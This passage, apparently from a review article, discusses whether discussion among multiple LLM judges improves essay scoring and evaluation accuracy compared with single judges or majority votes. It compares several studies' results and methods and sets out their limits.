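The single judge matched people best on every measure. People gave the essays an average of 3.49, and the single judge gave them 3.35. The strict and lenient pair settled on 2.90, well below the midpoint between the scores that the two roles gave alone, so the strict judge had more influence.

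Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the strict and lenient roles, because two neutral judges came close to the single judge's results. That is convincing for the level of the scores, but their figures suggest that discussion itself did most of the harm to the ranking of essays. The strict judge alone ranked the essays almost as well as the single judge did, whereas discussion between two neutral judges lowered the correlation from 0.504 to 0.451, about two-thirds of the loss with strict and lenient judges.

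If a judge is too harsh by the same amount on every essay, its user can add that amount back to each score, but this adjustment can't fix a bad ranking.

The strict role's instructions were also extreme, telling the judge to assume that a text had flaws unless the evidence clearly showed otherwise. Milder roles might do less harm. The neutral judges, by contrast, were too similar. They were copies of one model with identical prompts and no randomness in their word choice, so they should have started with nearly identical scores. Their discussion was close to one judge reviewing its own work four times.

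Hiding the judges' numbers from each other made the scores worse, so the judges were not simply being misled by those numbers. When two different models took the roles, no pair matched human judgments as closely as the best single judge, Gemma-3-27B.

Shared tastes among models may also limit how well any panel can judge subjective questions. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on the same questions about culture. When rating the quality of the work, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. If the judges all differ from people in the same way, there is no reason to expect discussion among them to correct the difference.

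### When discussion beats a vote

The results most favourable to discussion come from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They had seven copies of one model discuss each case for up to ten rounds, then compared the outcome with a majority vote by seven copies without discussion. Across six collections of judging and reasoning tasks, discussion scored higher in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and the same in one.

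The largest gain was on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers the response that follows the user's instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 77.8% with a vote and 81.8% with discussion. All four models improved on that test, perhaps because one judge can point to an instruction the others overlooked, and they can then check it.

Over all 22 comparisons, though, the average gain was only 0.3 points, and the results differed sharply between models.

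| Model | Average change from discussion (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.1 | +0.8 to +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +1.0 | 0 to +2.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −1.0 | −4.4 to +3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.5 | −7.8 to +2.3 |

(The Qwen row includes a version of the model that can read images.) Most of these changes are small relative to the reported standard errors of about two to four points, but Gemini improved on all six collections, which is harder to attribute to chance.

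These figures resolve much of the apparent conflict with less favourable studies. Choi and colleagues found that voting beat debate for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and these two models lost on average here too. The overall result looks positive mainly because of Gemini and Gemma. Capability alone does not explain the difference, since Gemma is the smallest of the four models.

Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion is more accurate than the opening vote under certain assumptions. They start from Estornell and Liu's formula, in which each message multiplies the weight of the ideas it supports. They assume that messages are independent once the underlying idea is fixed, and that at least one opening message supports the right idea more strongly than any other.

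Copies of one model are unlikely to meet the independence condition, because they share misconceptions. Several wrong messages can also outweigh a single right one in the formula. The six comparisons in which discussion did worse show that the theorem's conclusion does not always hold in practice.

Laddha and colleagues used a different task and a stricter baseline, the group's strongest member working alone. Three judges decided whether a student model's answer was correct. They could see the reference answer, and they criticised one another's verdicts over up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, run with different amounts of randomness, scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member.

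A judge that can already see the answer can learn little from its peers, so discussion has few chances to help on this task. The loss in the mixed group may also be partly due to vote dilution, as in Wynn and colleagues' debates. Even without discussion, the best vote of three top judges was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the 89.55% for the best judge alone.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues used identical copies, so their panels had no stronger member to outvote. Their baseline was also easier to beat because the vote used seven responses, while a discussion of ten rounds uses up to 70. They did not test whether judges that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds would have made the same gains. In Shu's experiment, judges changed about as many verdicts when they took a second look alone as when they held a full discussion.

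Discussion removed disagreement within these panels even when it made them more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between two responses, the judges on most panels were either all right or all wrong by the second round. Gemini's panels, each made up of seven copies of the model, were 68.1% accurate at the end, so their unanimous verdicts were right only about two-thirds of the time.
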